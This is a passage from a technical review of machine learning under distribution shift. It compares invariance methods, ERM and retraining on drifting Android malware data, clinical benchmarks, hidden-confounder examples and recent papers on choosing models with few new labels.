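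The second stage applies the contrastive loss to all months together and adds a gradient penalty, which is IRMv1's penalty averaged over months. Zheng and colleagues present it as an improvement on IRMv1 because each month has its own multiplier for the predictions, but their algorithm resets every multiplier to 1 before taking the derivative. Kamath and colleagues' objection that errors can cancel out within such a penalty also applies.

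The table shows F1 scores averaged over monthly tests. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The ERM detector is DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses an app's permissions, function calls and similar features. APIGraph merges function calls with similar meanings, so a renamed call still counts as the same feature. T-stability constrains features that behave unstably over time and works with a linear classifier.

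| Test year | ERM (DeepDrebin) | APIGraph | T-stability | TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.928 |
| 2016 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.877 |
| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.815 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.794 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| 2020 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.732 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| 2022 | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.688 |
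| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.635 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| 2024 | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.645 | 0.654 |
| 2025 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.636 | 0.654 |

DeepDrebin already uses dropout, a standard precaution against overfitting. Without dropout, ERM scored 0.856 in 2015 and 0.611 in 2023. TIF also improved two detectors that use other kinds of features, by 7 and 8 per cent in 2015. TIF's lead over ERM was largest in the first four years. From 2020 to 2023, the much simpler T-stability did almost as well as TIF, although it was worse than ERM at the start.

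We can express TIF's early lead as a delay by interpolating between scores. TIF falls to ERM's 2015 score about 15 months after ERM does, and to ERM's 2016 score about 13 months after. The scores decline very smoothly, even in 2025, when the data contain only 116 malicious apps, so they could be running averages since 2015. If so, the delays shrink to about eight and five months.

Invariance accounts for only part of the gain. When Zheng and colleagues removed the gradient penalty but kept both contrastive steps, the 2015 score was 0.913, so the penalty contributed 0.015 of the total improvement of 0.069. Its contribution rose to 0.044 in 2018 and was close to zero from 2020 to 2022. Without the second contrastive step, the penalty made no difference in 2015 but added about 0.025 from 2020 onwards.

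The choice of period matters about as much. With quarters as environments instead of months, TIF scored slightly lower in 2015 (0.915) but 0.033 higher in 2021 (0.750). A developer with only the 2014 data could not have known whether to use months or quarters.

### How natural is the drift?

Zheng and colleagues describe the drift in their data as natural, meaning that nobody designed the changes to defeat a known detector. They exclude such deliberate evasion, which is a harder problem than gradual change. Some of the drift comes from outside the malware trade. For instance, Airpush had to change how it ran in the background when Android 8.0 introduced restrictions.

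Malware writers cause much of the remaining drift by releasing new families, dropping old ones and obfuscating their code. Zheng and colleagues ended one experiment in 2021 because later apps used advanced packing, which hides code from the kind of analysis that produces the features. The developers of those apps may well have wanted to escape detection in general, even if they had never seen this detector. The data do not show which changes were made to escape detection and which were ordinary software development, and Zheng and colleagues accept that the causes of the drift are largely unobservable.

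TIF helped less with new families than with new versions of old ones. In the last of ten test periods, it raised the score from 0.714 to 0.756 for families in the training data and from 0.658 to 0.682 for those that were not.

### Earlier tests that found little benefit

Two studies from 2022 had given little reason to expect such gains. In one of them, Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones in six tasks. They compared ERM with 12 other methods, including versions of IRM, CORAL (which aligns the representations of different periods) and GroupDRO (which concentrates on the period with the largest loss). The table shows accuracy in per cent for every task except predicting deaths in hospital, for which it shows the AUROC times 100. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

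| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | IRM | CORAL | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
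| Subject of scientific preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 39.1 |

Predicting death was the only task on which all three methods beat ERM, and ERM's score there had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs. On three of the other tasks, all three scored several points below ERM. Training on the periods in sequence, which favours recent data, did better than ERM for preprints (about 50 per cent) and readmissions (62 to 66 per cent), but much worse for satellite images. Yao and colleagues chose all settings by performance on held-out data from the training years, which works against invariance.

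Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive care records from a Boston hospital in four periods between 2008 and 2019 to predict death, long stays, ventilation and sepsis. A sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.090 lower in 2017–2019 than a model trained on data from those later years. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the older model would miss five cases and raise 32 false alarms. Its results in 2008–2010 would have led doctors to expect four missed cases and 25 false alarms.

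Guo and colleagues then used data from 2008 to 2016 to train IRM, GroupDRO and three distribution-matching methods, and compared them with ERM trained on the same years. In 2017–2019, some were significantly better than ERM and some significantly worse, but no difference in AUROC exceeded 0.05. Tuning had chosen small penalty weights, and larger ones did not help either. But extending ERM's training data to end in 2016 instead of 2010 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, and training on 2017–2019 itself raised it by up to another 0.071.

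These results do not directly contradict TIF's. Guo and colleagues had only three training periods of three years each, whereas TIF used 12 months of data in which the mix of malware families was changing. Most of TIF's first-year gain also came from its contrastive steps, which neither study tested.

Later work has often tried other remedies. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether a developer can build next year's model from past ones by averaging their parameters or extrapolating their trend. No method consistently beat the latest model on news, preprints, satellite images and yearbook photographs. Like Arjovsky, they conclude that the problem cannot be solved without assumptions about how the data change. In medicine, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* examines networks pretrained on large numbers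 of unlabelled patient records, and *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* describes such networks as more robust over time.

### Compared with retraining

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps. They trained three malware detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them every quarter from 2013 to 2019. They scored each detector by averaging the share of malware it caught and the share of benign apps it correctly passed. Retraining improved this score by 23 per cent for Drebin, the linear detector whose features DeepDrebin uses, and by 15 and 16 per cent for the other two. TIF improved DeepDrebin's F1 by 7 per cent on average over its first seven years. The data and measures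 differ, but retraining seems to help two to three times as much as TIF.

Retraining need not be frequent. Molina-Coronado and colleagues also tried retraining only when a statistical test detected a drop in performance. This took seven or eight rounds, one every 10 to 12 months, and performance was only 2.3 per cent lower than with quarterly retraining, which took 28. TIF therefore extends a detector's life by roughly as much as one round of retraining does, since it adds five to 15 months. Zheng and colleagues' own comparison for 2015 is more favourable to TIF, which came close to the performance of a detector retrained every month on newly labelled apps and needed no new labels.

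When a developer retrains, old data may still be useful. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) models the shifts as random and derives how much weight past data should get. Its results may explain why weights that shrink exponentially as the data ages work well in practice.

A developer can also combine invariance with retraining. Zheng and colleagues updated a detector with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 for the next month fell below 0.90. From 2015 to 2021, an existing system for continual updating needed 65 updates (6,500 labelled apps), and the version with TIF needed 38 (3,800 apps). The average time between updates rose from 1.3 to 2.2 months. These figures leave out the labels needed to decide when to update, since calculating F1 requires knowing which apps are malicious. Zheng and colleagues used this F1 threshold only to make the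 comparison fair, and suggest that a real system could rely on the model's uncertainty instead.

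## What happens when an unmeasured cause shifts?

Most datasets leave out some cause of the label. If that cause also influences the features, it is a hidden confounder. When its distribution shifts, even the relation between the label and its measured causal parents can change.

### How one hidden change moves every distribution

Let U be the hidden confounder. A classifier that receives only the features X learns an average over the values of U:

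P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, U=u) · P(U=u|X), with the sum over all values u

For features X, label Y and an unmeasured cause U, P(Y|X) is the average of P(Y|X,U) over the values of U, weighted by P(U|X). P(Y|X,U) may be the same everywhere, but P(U|X) depends on how common each value of U is, so P(Y|X) can change when P(U) does. P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) are also averages over U, so a change in P(U) can shift all four distributions together. P(X,Y|U) stays the same, but nobody can compute it without measuring U.

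When an unmeasured cause U shifts, P(Y|X) is stable if U influences only the features and the features cause the label, while P(X|Y) is stable if U influences only the label and the label causes the features. Neither is stable when U influences both. Yet according to *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), many methods for transferring statistical results to a new population assume that P(U|X) is the same in both populations.

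### A trend that reverses

Suppose disease severity Y depends on exposure to pollution X and on how urban a patient's surroundings are, U, which nobody records. City patients breathe dirtier air but live closer to specialists, who keep the disease in check:

X = U + noise

Y = X − 3U + noise

Both noise terms follow N(0,1). U is 0 for everyone at a rural hospital and 2 for everyone at a city hospital. Within each hospital, one more unit of exposure goes with one more unit of severity. But average exposure and average severity are both 0 at the rural hospital, while at the city hospital they are 2 and −4. Least squares on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals therefore gives Y = −1.5 − 0.5X, where the slope has the wrong sign. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

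The pooled line has a mean squared error of 5.5 at both hospitals, against 1 for separate lines fitted at each. V-REx penalises differences in loss between the hospitals, but the pooled line has none, so V-REx chooses it. GroupDRO, which minimises the largest loss, chooses the same line. Invariant causal prediction rejects both {X} and the empty set.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues describe a simulation of this kind in which IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO all learned a trend with the wrong sign. A linear regression recovered the right sign when they also gave it summary statistics of each environment's features, such as the mean and quantiles. In the two-hospital example, average exposure equals U, so a regression on a patient's exposure and the hospital's average gives Y = X − 3·(average exposure), with an error of 1. This equation is also right at a third hospital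 where U = 4, while the pooled line has an error of 23.5.

### Predictive information, term by term

Reddy and colleagues published their preprint in May 2025 and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026 under the same title. They want to explain why ERM often matches or beats invariance methods, and why models with all the features did best in Nastl and Hardt's experiments. Their tool is mutual information. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A;B|C) is the average reduction for someone who already knows C. With E for the environment, φ for the representation and Ŷ for the prediction, they write the information that the prediction carries about the label as

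I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − ½·I(φ;E|Y) + ½·I(Y;E) + ½·I(φ;E) − ½·I(Y;E|φ) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

The table explains each term and gives its approximate value in the two-hospital example, where φ is exposure and Ŷ is the pooled line.

| Term | Name | What it measures | Bits in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(φ;Y\|E) | Conditional informativeness | What the representation reveals about the label within an environment | 0.5 |
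| I(φ;E\|Y) | Variation | How much the representation differs between environments among cases with the same label | 0.3 |
| I(Y;E) | Label shift | How much the label's distribution differs between environments | 0.7 |
| I(φ;E) | Feature shift | How much the representation's distribution differs between environments | 0.5 |
| I(Y;E\|φ) | Concept shift | How much the label differs between environments among cases with the same representation | 0.5 |
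| I(φ;Y\|Ŷ) | Residual | Information about the label that the representation has but the prediction loses | 0 |

The formula requires only that the prediction be computed from the representation. It comes from two identities that hold for any distribution:

I(φ;Y) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)

I(φ;Y) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)

Averaging them and subtracting the residual gives the decomposition, which shows how enforcing an invariance can do harm. For example, DANN reduces feature shift, which has a plus sign in the decomposition.

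The main theorem adds causal conditions. U must influence both the features and the label, the environments must differ in P(U), and the features must either all cause the label or all be effects of it. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the four middle terms then cancel, leaving

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

To maximise the formula's value, a developer should keep all the information the features contain about the label within each environment and use all of it in the prediction. Removing differences between environments does not in itself increase that value. This is the argument for learning relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

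The proof has a gap. When the features cause the label, it relies on variation being at least as large as feature shift and label shift being at least as large as concept shift. The two identities imply that label shift minus concept shift equals feature shift minus variation, so both inequalities can hold only if both differences are zero, which the causal graph does not ensure. The two-hospital example meets the theorem's conditions, yet its feature shift exceeds its variation and the middle terms add about 0.2 bits. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the middle terms cancel. However, Reddy and colleagues report that the differences were close to zero in their benchmark data, so the result may still be a fair approximation there.

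Predictive information is also a poor guide to accuracy. Any line with a non-zero slope carries the same information about severity, because we can convert one line's predictions into another's. The pooled line therefore scores as well as the correct one, despite having the wrong sign. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, a two-class classifier that always gives the wrong answer and so has maximal predictive information. A developer can use the theorem to decide what information to keep, but it doesn't specify how to turn that information into a prediction at a new hospital whose U is unknown.

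Some researchers favour mixtures of experts, in which each expert is a predictor for one value of the confounder. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant and Ribeiro, 2024) proposes a method of this type that needs only one additional variable. It assumes that every value of the confounder in the new environment also occurred in training, so it doesn't cover a hospital with U = 4 if that value was absent from the training data. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) has a similar limit. Its guarantee covers affine combinations of the training environments (weighted sums whose weights add up to 1) but not "unsuspected events".

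### Features that stand in for the confounder

A feature that contains information about U can help predict the label even if it neither causes the label nor results from it. Traffic noise at a patient's home, for example, might be a proxy for urban surroundings. Suppose each proxy equals U plus independent random error with variance 1. The table shows the results of fitting least squares to the pooled data from the two hospitals under this assumption.

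| Number of proxies | Weight on exposure | Error at the two training hospitals | Error at a new hospital with U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 5.50 | 23.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

As the number of proxies grows, the weight on exposure approaches its causal value of 1, and ordinary training becomes more accurate at both old and new hospitals. The gain comes entirely from lower concept shift, because U does not vary within a hospital. Reddy and colleagues argue that where U does vary within a hospital, proxies also raise conditional informativeness. They expect feature shift and variation to rise as well, and warn that a developer may have to control the extra variation. More proxies also led to lower error in their own simulations.

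Health insurance through an employer, which helped to predict income in a new region, may be a proxy for an unmeasured confounder. But a proxy becomes unreliable if its relation to the confounder changes. For example, if a city resurfaces its roads with quieter material, a model that uses traffic noise to distinguish city patients from rural ones will treat city patients as rural and overestimate the severity of their illness.

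### Does confounding explain the strength of ordinary training?

Reddy and colleagues tested five methods on eight tabular tasks from TableShift, using Nastl and Hardt's three nested groups of features. The table shows the average out-of-domain accuracy, in per cent, reported in the preprint.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (ERM) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
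| Neural network (ERM) | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| GroupDRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Boosted trees did best with every group of features, and IRM trailed them by 9 to 14 points. Nearly all of the trees' improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, many of which may be real causes that the strict list leaves out. Adding the remaining features improved the trees by only 0.28 points and reduced the accuracy of three of the other four methods. This only weakly supports the idea that non-causal proxies explain the results.

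The comparison with IRM is also hard to interpret. These figures average over five random settings per method, without tuning. In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five tasks, and IRM's accuracy was 65.5 per cent, against 80.9 for the neural network trained by ERM. But on the diabetes task, IRM averaged 43.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 31.9 points across random seeds, although predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would be right about 83 per cent of the time. On three other tasks, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places for all five seeds, as it would be if the network gave everyone the same answer. Training seems to have failed in these runs, so they are weak evidence of how a successfully learned invariant predictor would perform.

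Reddy and colleagues report that P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all shifted in all eight tasks, and they present this as evidence that hidden confounding is common. Hidden confounding can produce this pattern, but so can other changes. In the running example, a hospital with a more sensitive analyser and more exposed patients differs in all four distributions without any hidden confounder. The paper's estimates of concept shift are also too large to be right. Seven of the eight lie between 1.88 and 2.14, but a label with two classes contains at most 1 bit of information.

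Hidden confounding could explain why invariance methods gain nothing, because the measured features may contain no invariant set. It doesn't by itself explain why ERM does well in new environments. In the two-hospital example, ERM gets the sign wrong and fails badly at the third hospital. For ERM to do well, something else must hold, such as the features including proxies for the confounder or the confounder shifting only a little. Mild shifts would favour ERM even without confounding, as critics of existing benchmarks have argued.

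Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, offer a more specific explanation for boosted trees. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, they argue that boosting finds suitable environments by itself and then maximises predictive performance within them. If so, a developer would not have to record the environments. But in the TableShift results, boosted trees also beat the neural network in-domain, by 85.2 to 83.6 per cent with all features, so part of their lead is unrelated to shift.

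### A different invariance for confounded data

*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, May 2026) proposes building on the part of a confounded prediction that may stay stable. It splits P(Y|X) into abduction, the inference from the features to the hidden variable, P(U|X), and deduction, the prediction from both, P(Y|X,U). In its example, a panel of people answers moral questions. To predict an answer, a model implicitly infers what sort of person chose to respond and what such a person would say. A new panel may attract different people, which changes the abduction, but people with the same values still give the same answers, so the deduction stays the same.

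The data determine the combined prediction but not the two factors. Many pairs fit equally well, and each pair implies different predictions for a new environment. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore search for a classifier that does well under the worst of them. They start with a pretrained representation φ(x) and assume that matrices Aₛ (one per environment s) and D (shared by all) give the abduction and the deduction:

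P(U|x) = softmax(Aₛ′φ(x)) and P(Y=1|x,U) = sigmoid(D′φ(x))

Softmax and sigmoid turn numbers into probabilities. A "representation transplant" from environment s to environment t then multiplies φ(x) by

I + L(Aₛ − Aₜ)′

where I is the identity matrix and L satisfies Aₛ′L = I in every environment and D′L = 0. The result is the representation that a case with the same inferred U and the same label probabilities would have in environment t. The training procedure, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), works as follows:

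1. Train a classifier by ERM.
2. Let an adversary choose the matrices, within the limits set by the training data, so that the transplanted cases form a new environment where the classifier does badly.
3. Add this environment to a collection and retrain the classifier to minimise its largest loss over the collection.
4. Repeat until the largest loss stops changing.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that CRO approaches the lowest possible worst-case risk over the environments that their assumptions allow. The proof requires unlimited data, features with finitely many possible values, searches that always find the optimum, and the linear form above. Transplants between environments, including the unseen one, must also always produce representations that occur in the destination environment, which they note nobody can check for the new environment. If transplants miss such representations by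 at most ε, the worst-case risk rises by at most a constant times ε, provided the classifier changes smoothly and avoids extreme probabilities.

The assumption of stable deduction is weaker than it looks. A hidden variable U that copied the label would satisfy it under any shift, because the label would then follow from U in the same way everywhere. The guarantee's substantive assumptions are therefore the linear form and the condition on transplants, which concern a neural network's representation more than the world.

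On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, CRO reached 76.0 per cent accuracy, while 14 other methods, including ERM and IRM, scored about 10 per cent. All of them were tuned by accuracy in the training environments. CRO's score matches the limit of about 75 per cent for a classifier that uses only the digit. The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It requires the representation to have at least (K + 2)·r dimensions for K training environments and a hidden variable with r values, which limits r to 32 here, but CRO worked equally well up to r = 113.

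Results on ordinary images were much closer. CRO averaged 84.6 per cent on PACS, below ERM's 85.5. It had the highest average on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four styles, with 69.3 per cent to 68.7 for CORAL, the next best method. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that artistic style in PACS changes the deduction as well as the abduction, because a shape that people read as one object in a sketch may look like another in a photograph.

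### Shifts that leave no trace in the features

Before labels arrive, a developer can compare only the distribution of the features in training and deployment, so no method can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. The simplest case is a shift in a hidden cause that affects the label but none of the features, such as the introduction of a new treatment that nobody records.

Even a confounder can shift without changing the distribution of the features if it has more possible values than the features can distinguish. Suppose U is low, medium or high, and 20, 50 and 80 per cent of patients at these levels, respectively, have high exposure. The probability of illness is 10 per cent at the first two levels and 60 per cent at the third. If everyone at the old hospital is at the medium level, half have high exposure, and 10 per cent of those with high exposure are ill. If the new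 hospital's patients are half low and half high, half still have high exposure, but 50 per cent of those with high exposure are ill.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, also separate shifts into observable and unobservable components, and find that established methods for language models address only the observable ones. The omitted variables can bias a model's evaluation as well as its training, so an estimate of its accuracy in the new setting may be wrong too.

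A visible change in the features can also have more than one explanation. Suppose average exposure at a new hospital is 4. If the hospital serves a very large city with U = 4, average severity is −8, but if it serves a village next to a factory, with U = 0, average severity is 4. Exposure has the same distribution in both cases, so the regression on the hospital's average exposure predicts −8 for both. A measurement of traffic noise would help to tell the city from the village, but a developer who recorded only exposure needs diagnoses from the new hospital to distinguish them.

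## Does causal knowledge still help once data from the new setting arrive?

A hospital that starts using a classifier records new patients' features immediately, but confirmed diagnoses cost money and may take months. Causal knowledge can help a developer use both kinds of data. Before any diagnoses arrive, the developer can combine it with the features to detect a change in how the label arises. It can also reduce the number of models the developer has to choose between once a few diagnoses are available to test them.

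### Detecting a change in the label's own mechanism

The guarantees for causal predictors hold only if the label's mechanism stays the same. Suppose a new treatment makes pollution less harmful, so that severity in the running example becomes Y = a·X1 + noise, with an unknown a below 1. The causal predictor X1 now overestimates the severity of heavily exposed patients, and no set of features is invariant.

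The hospital can still find *a* without measuring anyone's severity if its analyser has the same sensitivity, *c*, as the one used in training. The average reading at exposure *x* is *c·a·x*. If *c* is 2 and the average reading rises by 0.8 for each unit of exposure, *a* is 0.4. Du and Xiang (2022) developed this idea for linear models in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*.

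Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend it to class labels. They call the property they need environment-label separation. It holds for a set of features S if, in every environment e,

P(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x))

The function ψₑ can differ between environments, but a developer can estimate it from unlabelled cases because it does not involve the label. The developer can learn ρ_y, which does involve the label, from the training data because it is the same in every environment.

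With two classes, one stable effect of the label is enough to construct both functions. Let Z be a symptom and x the patient's exposure. Write g₁(x) for the average of Z among ill patients with exposure x, g₀(x) for the average among healthy ones, and pₑ(x) for the probability of illness in environment e. The average of Z among all patients with exposure x is then

Eₑ[Z|x] = g₁(x)·pₑ(x) + g₀(x)·(1 − pₑ(x))

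This is a linear equation with one unknown, and its solution is

pₑ(x) = (Eₑ[Z|x] − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x))

The average Eₑ[Z|x] plays the role of ψₑ, and the rest of the formula is ρ.

The symptom appears in 80 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy, whatever their exposure. If 38 per cent of highly exposed patients at a new practice have it, and 17 per cent of the others, the probability of illness is (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70, or 40 per cent, for the highly exposed and (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70, or 10 per cent, for the rest. The correction for a change in prevalence does this calculation once for the whole practice. Repeating it at each level of exposure allows for any change in the relation between exposure and illness.

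The resulting classifier predicts from x alone, so it gives every highly exposed patient a probability of 40 per cent. Updating on the symptom with Bayes' theorem would give 84 per cent for those who have it and 13 per cent for those who don't. A developer could add this step, since the method already assumes that the symptom's mechanism is stable.

### When the equation gives the wrong answer

Goddard and Xiang's sufficient conditions are demanding:

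- The mechanism of Z, including its noise, must be the same in training and in the new setting.
- The features in S must include all the other causes of Z and nothing that the label affects.
- The averages g₁(x) and g₀(x) must differ.
- With L classes there are L − 1 unknown probabilities, so the developer needs L − 1 stable effects of the label. Goddard and Xiang also offer a version that needs only one, but it assumes that the class probabilities follow a logistic model.

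An unmeasured cause of the label does no harm unless it also affects Z. This is an advantage over invariant causal prediction, which can fail when there are hidden confounders.

The first condition fails if the disease is milder at the new practice, and unlabelled data cannot distinguish a milder disease from a rarer one. If 40 per cent of highly exposed patients are ill but only 60 per cent of the ill show the symptom, the formula puts the proportion who are ill at 29 per cent. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) gives an example in which three different changes produce the same distribution of features: a shift of 3 in the feature's mechanism, a shift of 1.5 in the label's, or a shift of 1 in each. Some violations can be detected. If 85 per cent of highly exposed patients had the symptom, the formula would return an impossible probability of 107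 per cent.

A weak symptom gives an imprecise estimate of the probability of illness even if its mechanism is stable. If the symptom appears in 30 per cent of the ill and 20 per cent of the healthy, the formula divides by the difference, 0.10, so a sampling error of 2 percentage points in the symptom's frequency becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate.

Because the developer may not know which features are stable effects of the label, Goddard and Xiang's algorithm tries every choice of effects and of S. It scores each choice by the error rate that the classifier's own probabilities imply in the new setting, plus a penalty if the average residual of Z differs between training environments. This penalty can reveal an effect whose mechanism varied during training, but not one whose mechanism first changes at the new hospital. The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of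 features.

### Simulations and a light tunnel

Goddard and Xiang simulated labels with one to five causes. The shift was severe, with the coefficients linking the causes to the label between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 in the test. With two classes and one stable effect, their method was about 95 per cent accurate, while an ordinary neural network averaged about 45 per cent. Stabilised regression averaged about 50 per cent because it rarely found an acceptable set of features. With more classes and only one stable effect, their method was less accurate but still beat the others. The simulation satisfied their method's main assumption by design, so it shows that the algorithm can find a stable effect when there is one.

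The test on real data used a light tunnel, a tabletop apparatus in which a coloured lamp shines through two polarisers onto sensors. Researchers know its causal graph from the physics and can intervene on its parts. The task was to classify the brightness of the lamp's green component as one of three levels. Each environment drew the brightness from a low, medium or high range, and Goddard and Xiang trained on two environments and tested on the third. The neural network version of their method had the highest accuracy in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most about 50 per cent accuracy when the test range was low or high, and 25 per cent when it was medium.

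These baselines are weak for this task. The experimenters set the lamp's brightness directly, so the label's mechanism changed essentially only in how common each brightness level was. Label-shift corrections handle that kind of change using unlabelled data, but the comparison did not include one. The experiment shows that the method works on a physical system, but the harder case, in which the label's causes start to act differently, has been tested only in simulation.

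### A few labels and a list of candidates

Once some diagnoses arrive, the hospital could train a new model on those alone, but with few labels that model will be inaccurate. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when causal knowledge lets a developer do better. Their theory covers linear regression with squared error.

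Causal knowledge can be represented as a list of candidate feature sets, each of which might be invariant between the old setting and the new one. Suppose the developer of a skin cancer classifier knows that one symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone, but does not know whether a second symptom does. The list contains two sets, one with only the causes of the disease and one with the causes plus the second symptom. If the developer has a complete selection diagram, which shows the causal graph and which mechanisms shift, and there are no hidden confounders, the list contains only one set, called the stable blanket. With hidden confounders, the list can grow exponentially with the number of features even if the diagram is complete.

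The developer fits one predictor per candidate set on the plentiful old data and uses the n new labels to decide between them. The margin of a candidate is its expected error in the new setting minus that of the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues prove that the developer can match the best of M candidates if the margins are at least about

log(M) / n

This result requires ample old data and a best candidate that is close to the best possible linear predictor. The paper also proves that, with two candidates and n below about 1/margin, any algorithm will on some problems have a substantial chance of an excess error of at least an eighth of the margin. The two results depend on n and the margin in the same way. Whether longer lists of candidates require the factor log(M) is an open question.

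The limit is less serious than it may seem, because choosing the wrong one of two candidates adds only the margin between them to the error. With n labels, a margin is too small to detect if it is below about 1/n, whereas retraining on d features has an excess error of about d/n. The number of candidate sets, M, matters more. With 20 features, listing every subset gives a log(M) of 13.9, which is not much less than 20, so choosing from that list has little advantage over retraining. If causal knowledge reduces the list to eight sets, log(M) falls to 2.1.

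### The two-step procedure

Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels seems natural, but its guarantee is weak. The excess error can be about √(log(M)/n), which for 100 candidates and 100 labels is 0.21, whereas log(M)/n is 0.05. This simple choice can also do worse than retraining, a failure called negative transfer. Kostin and colleagues' procedure avoids both problems:

1. Split the new labels into two halves. Fit a fresh model to the first half, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the fresh model's by more than sampling error of order d/n would explain. If no candidate survives, return the fresh model.
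2. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average, giving more weight to those with lower error. Discard any candidate whose predictions are further than about log(M)/n from the average, where M is now the number of survivors. Repeat until a round discards nothing, and return the average. If a round would discard every candidate, return the one closest to the average.

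The first step protects the developer when every candidate on the list is bad, for example because the label's mechanism has changed. The candidates' predictions then differ from the fresh model's, and the procedure falls back on retraining. The second step averages candidates because no method that picks a single one can guarantee an excess error of order log(M)/n for every list.

The guarantee applies only once there are about d·log(d) labels, where d is the number of features, or roughly 60 labels for 20 features. Beyond that, higher accuracy does not require more labels. Retraining needs about d/ε labels to get within ε of the best linear predictor, while a good candidate with a large margin may already be that close.

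### The margin in the running example

Suppose the hospital trained on data from an analyser with sensitivity 1 and has two candidate models, one using exposure alone and the other using exposure plus the reading. The table shows their mean squared errors at a new hospital and the number of labels needed, estimated as log(2)/margin. This estimate omits the theorem's constants, which depend on the noise and the range of the data, so the last column shows only how the number needed scales.

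| Sensitivity at the new hospital | Exposure alone | Both features | Margin | log(2)/margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 35 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.3 |

A few labels are enough to choose when the analyser has changed very little or a lot. The choice is hard only when the analyser has changed a moderate amount, which is also when the choice matters least.

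Retraining on labels from the new setting can beat both candidate predictors. At a sensitivity of 0.4, a predictor refitted to the new analyser could reach an error of 0.86, well below both candidates. Fitting it on only n labels adds roughly 0.86·2/n to that error, so it overtakes both after about 15 labels, far fewer than the 35 needed to tell the candidates apart. At a sensitivity of −1, the reading is as informative as before, but its relationship to the outcome is reversed. The causal predictor ignores the reading and has an error of 1. A refitted model could reach 0.5 and would overtake the causal predictor after a handful of labels. With 200 features instead of two, the same improvement would take a few hundred labels. At a sensitivity of 0, exposure alone is already the best possible predictor, so retraining can only approach its error.

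Kostin and colleagues give an example with two causes and two symptoms. The mechanism of one symptom is stable, while both causes and the other symptom shift by an amount t. A model that leaves out the shifted symptom has an error of 1/2 at every t. A model that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so it is better until t reaches about 1.2. In simulations with four labels, the procedure did well at small and large shifts, but at medium shifts its error was higher than the invariant predictor's. Using eight labels removed much of this excess error.

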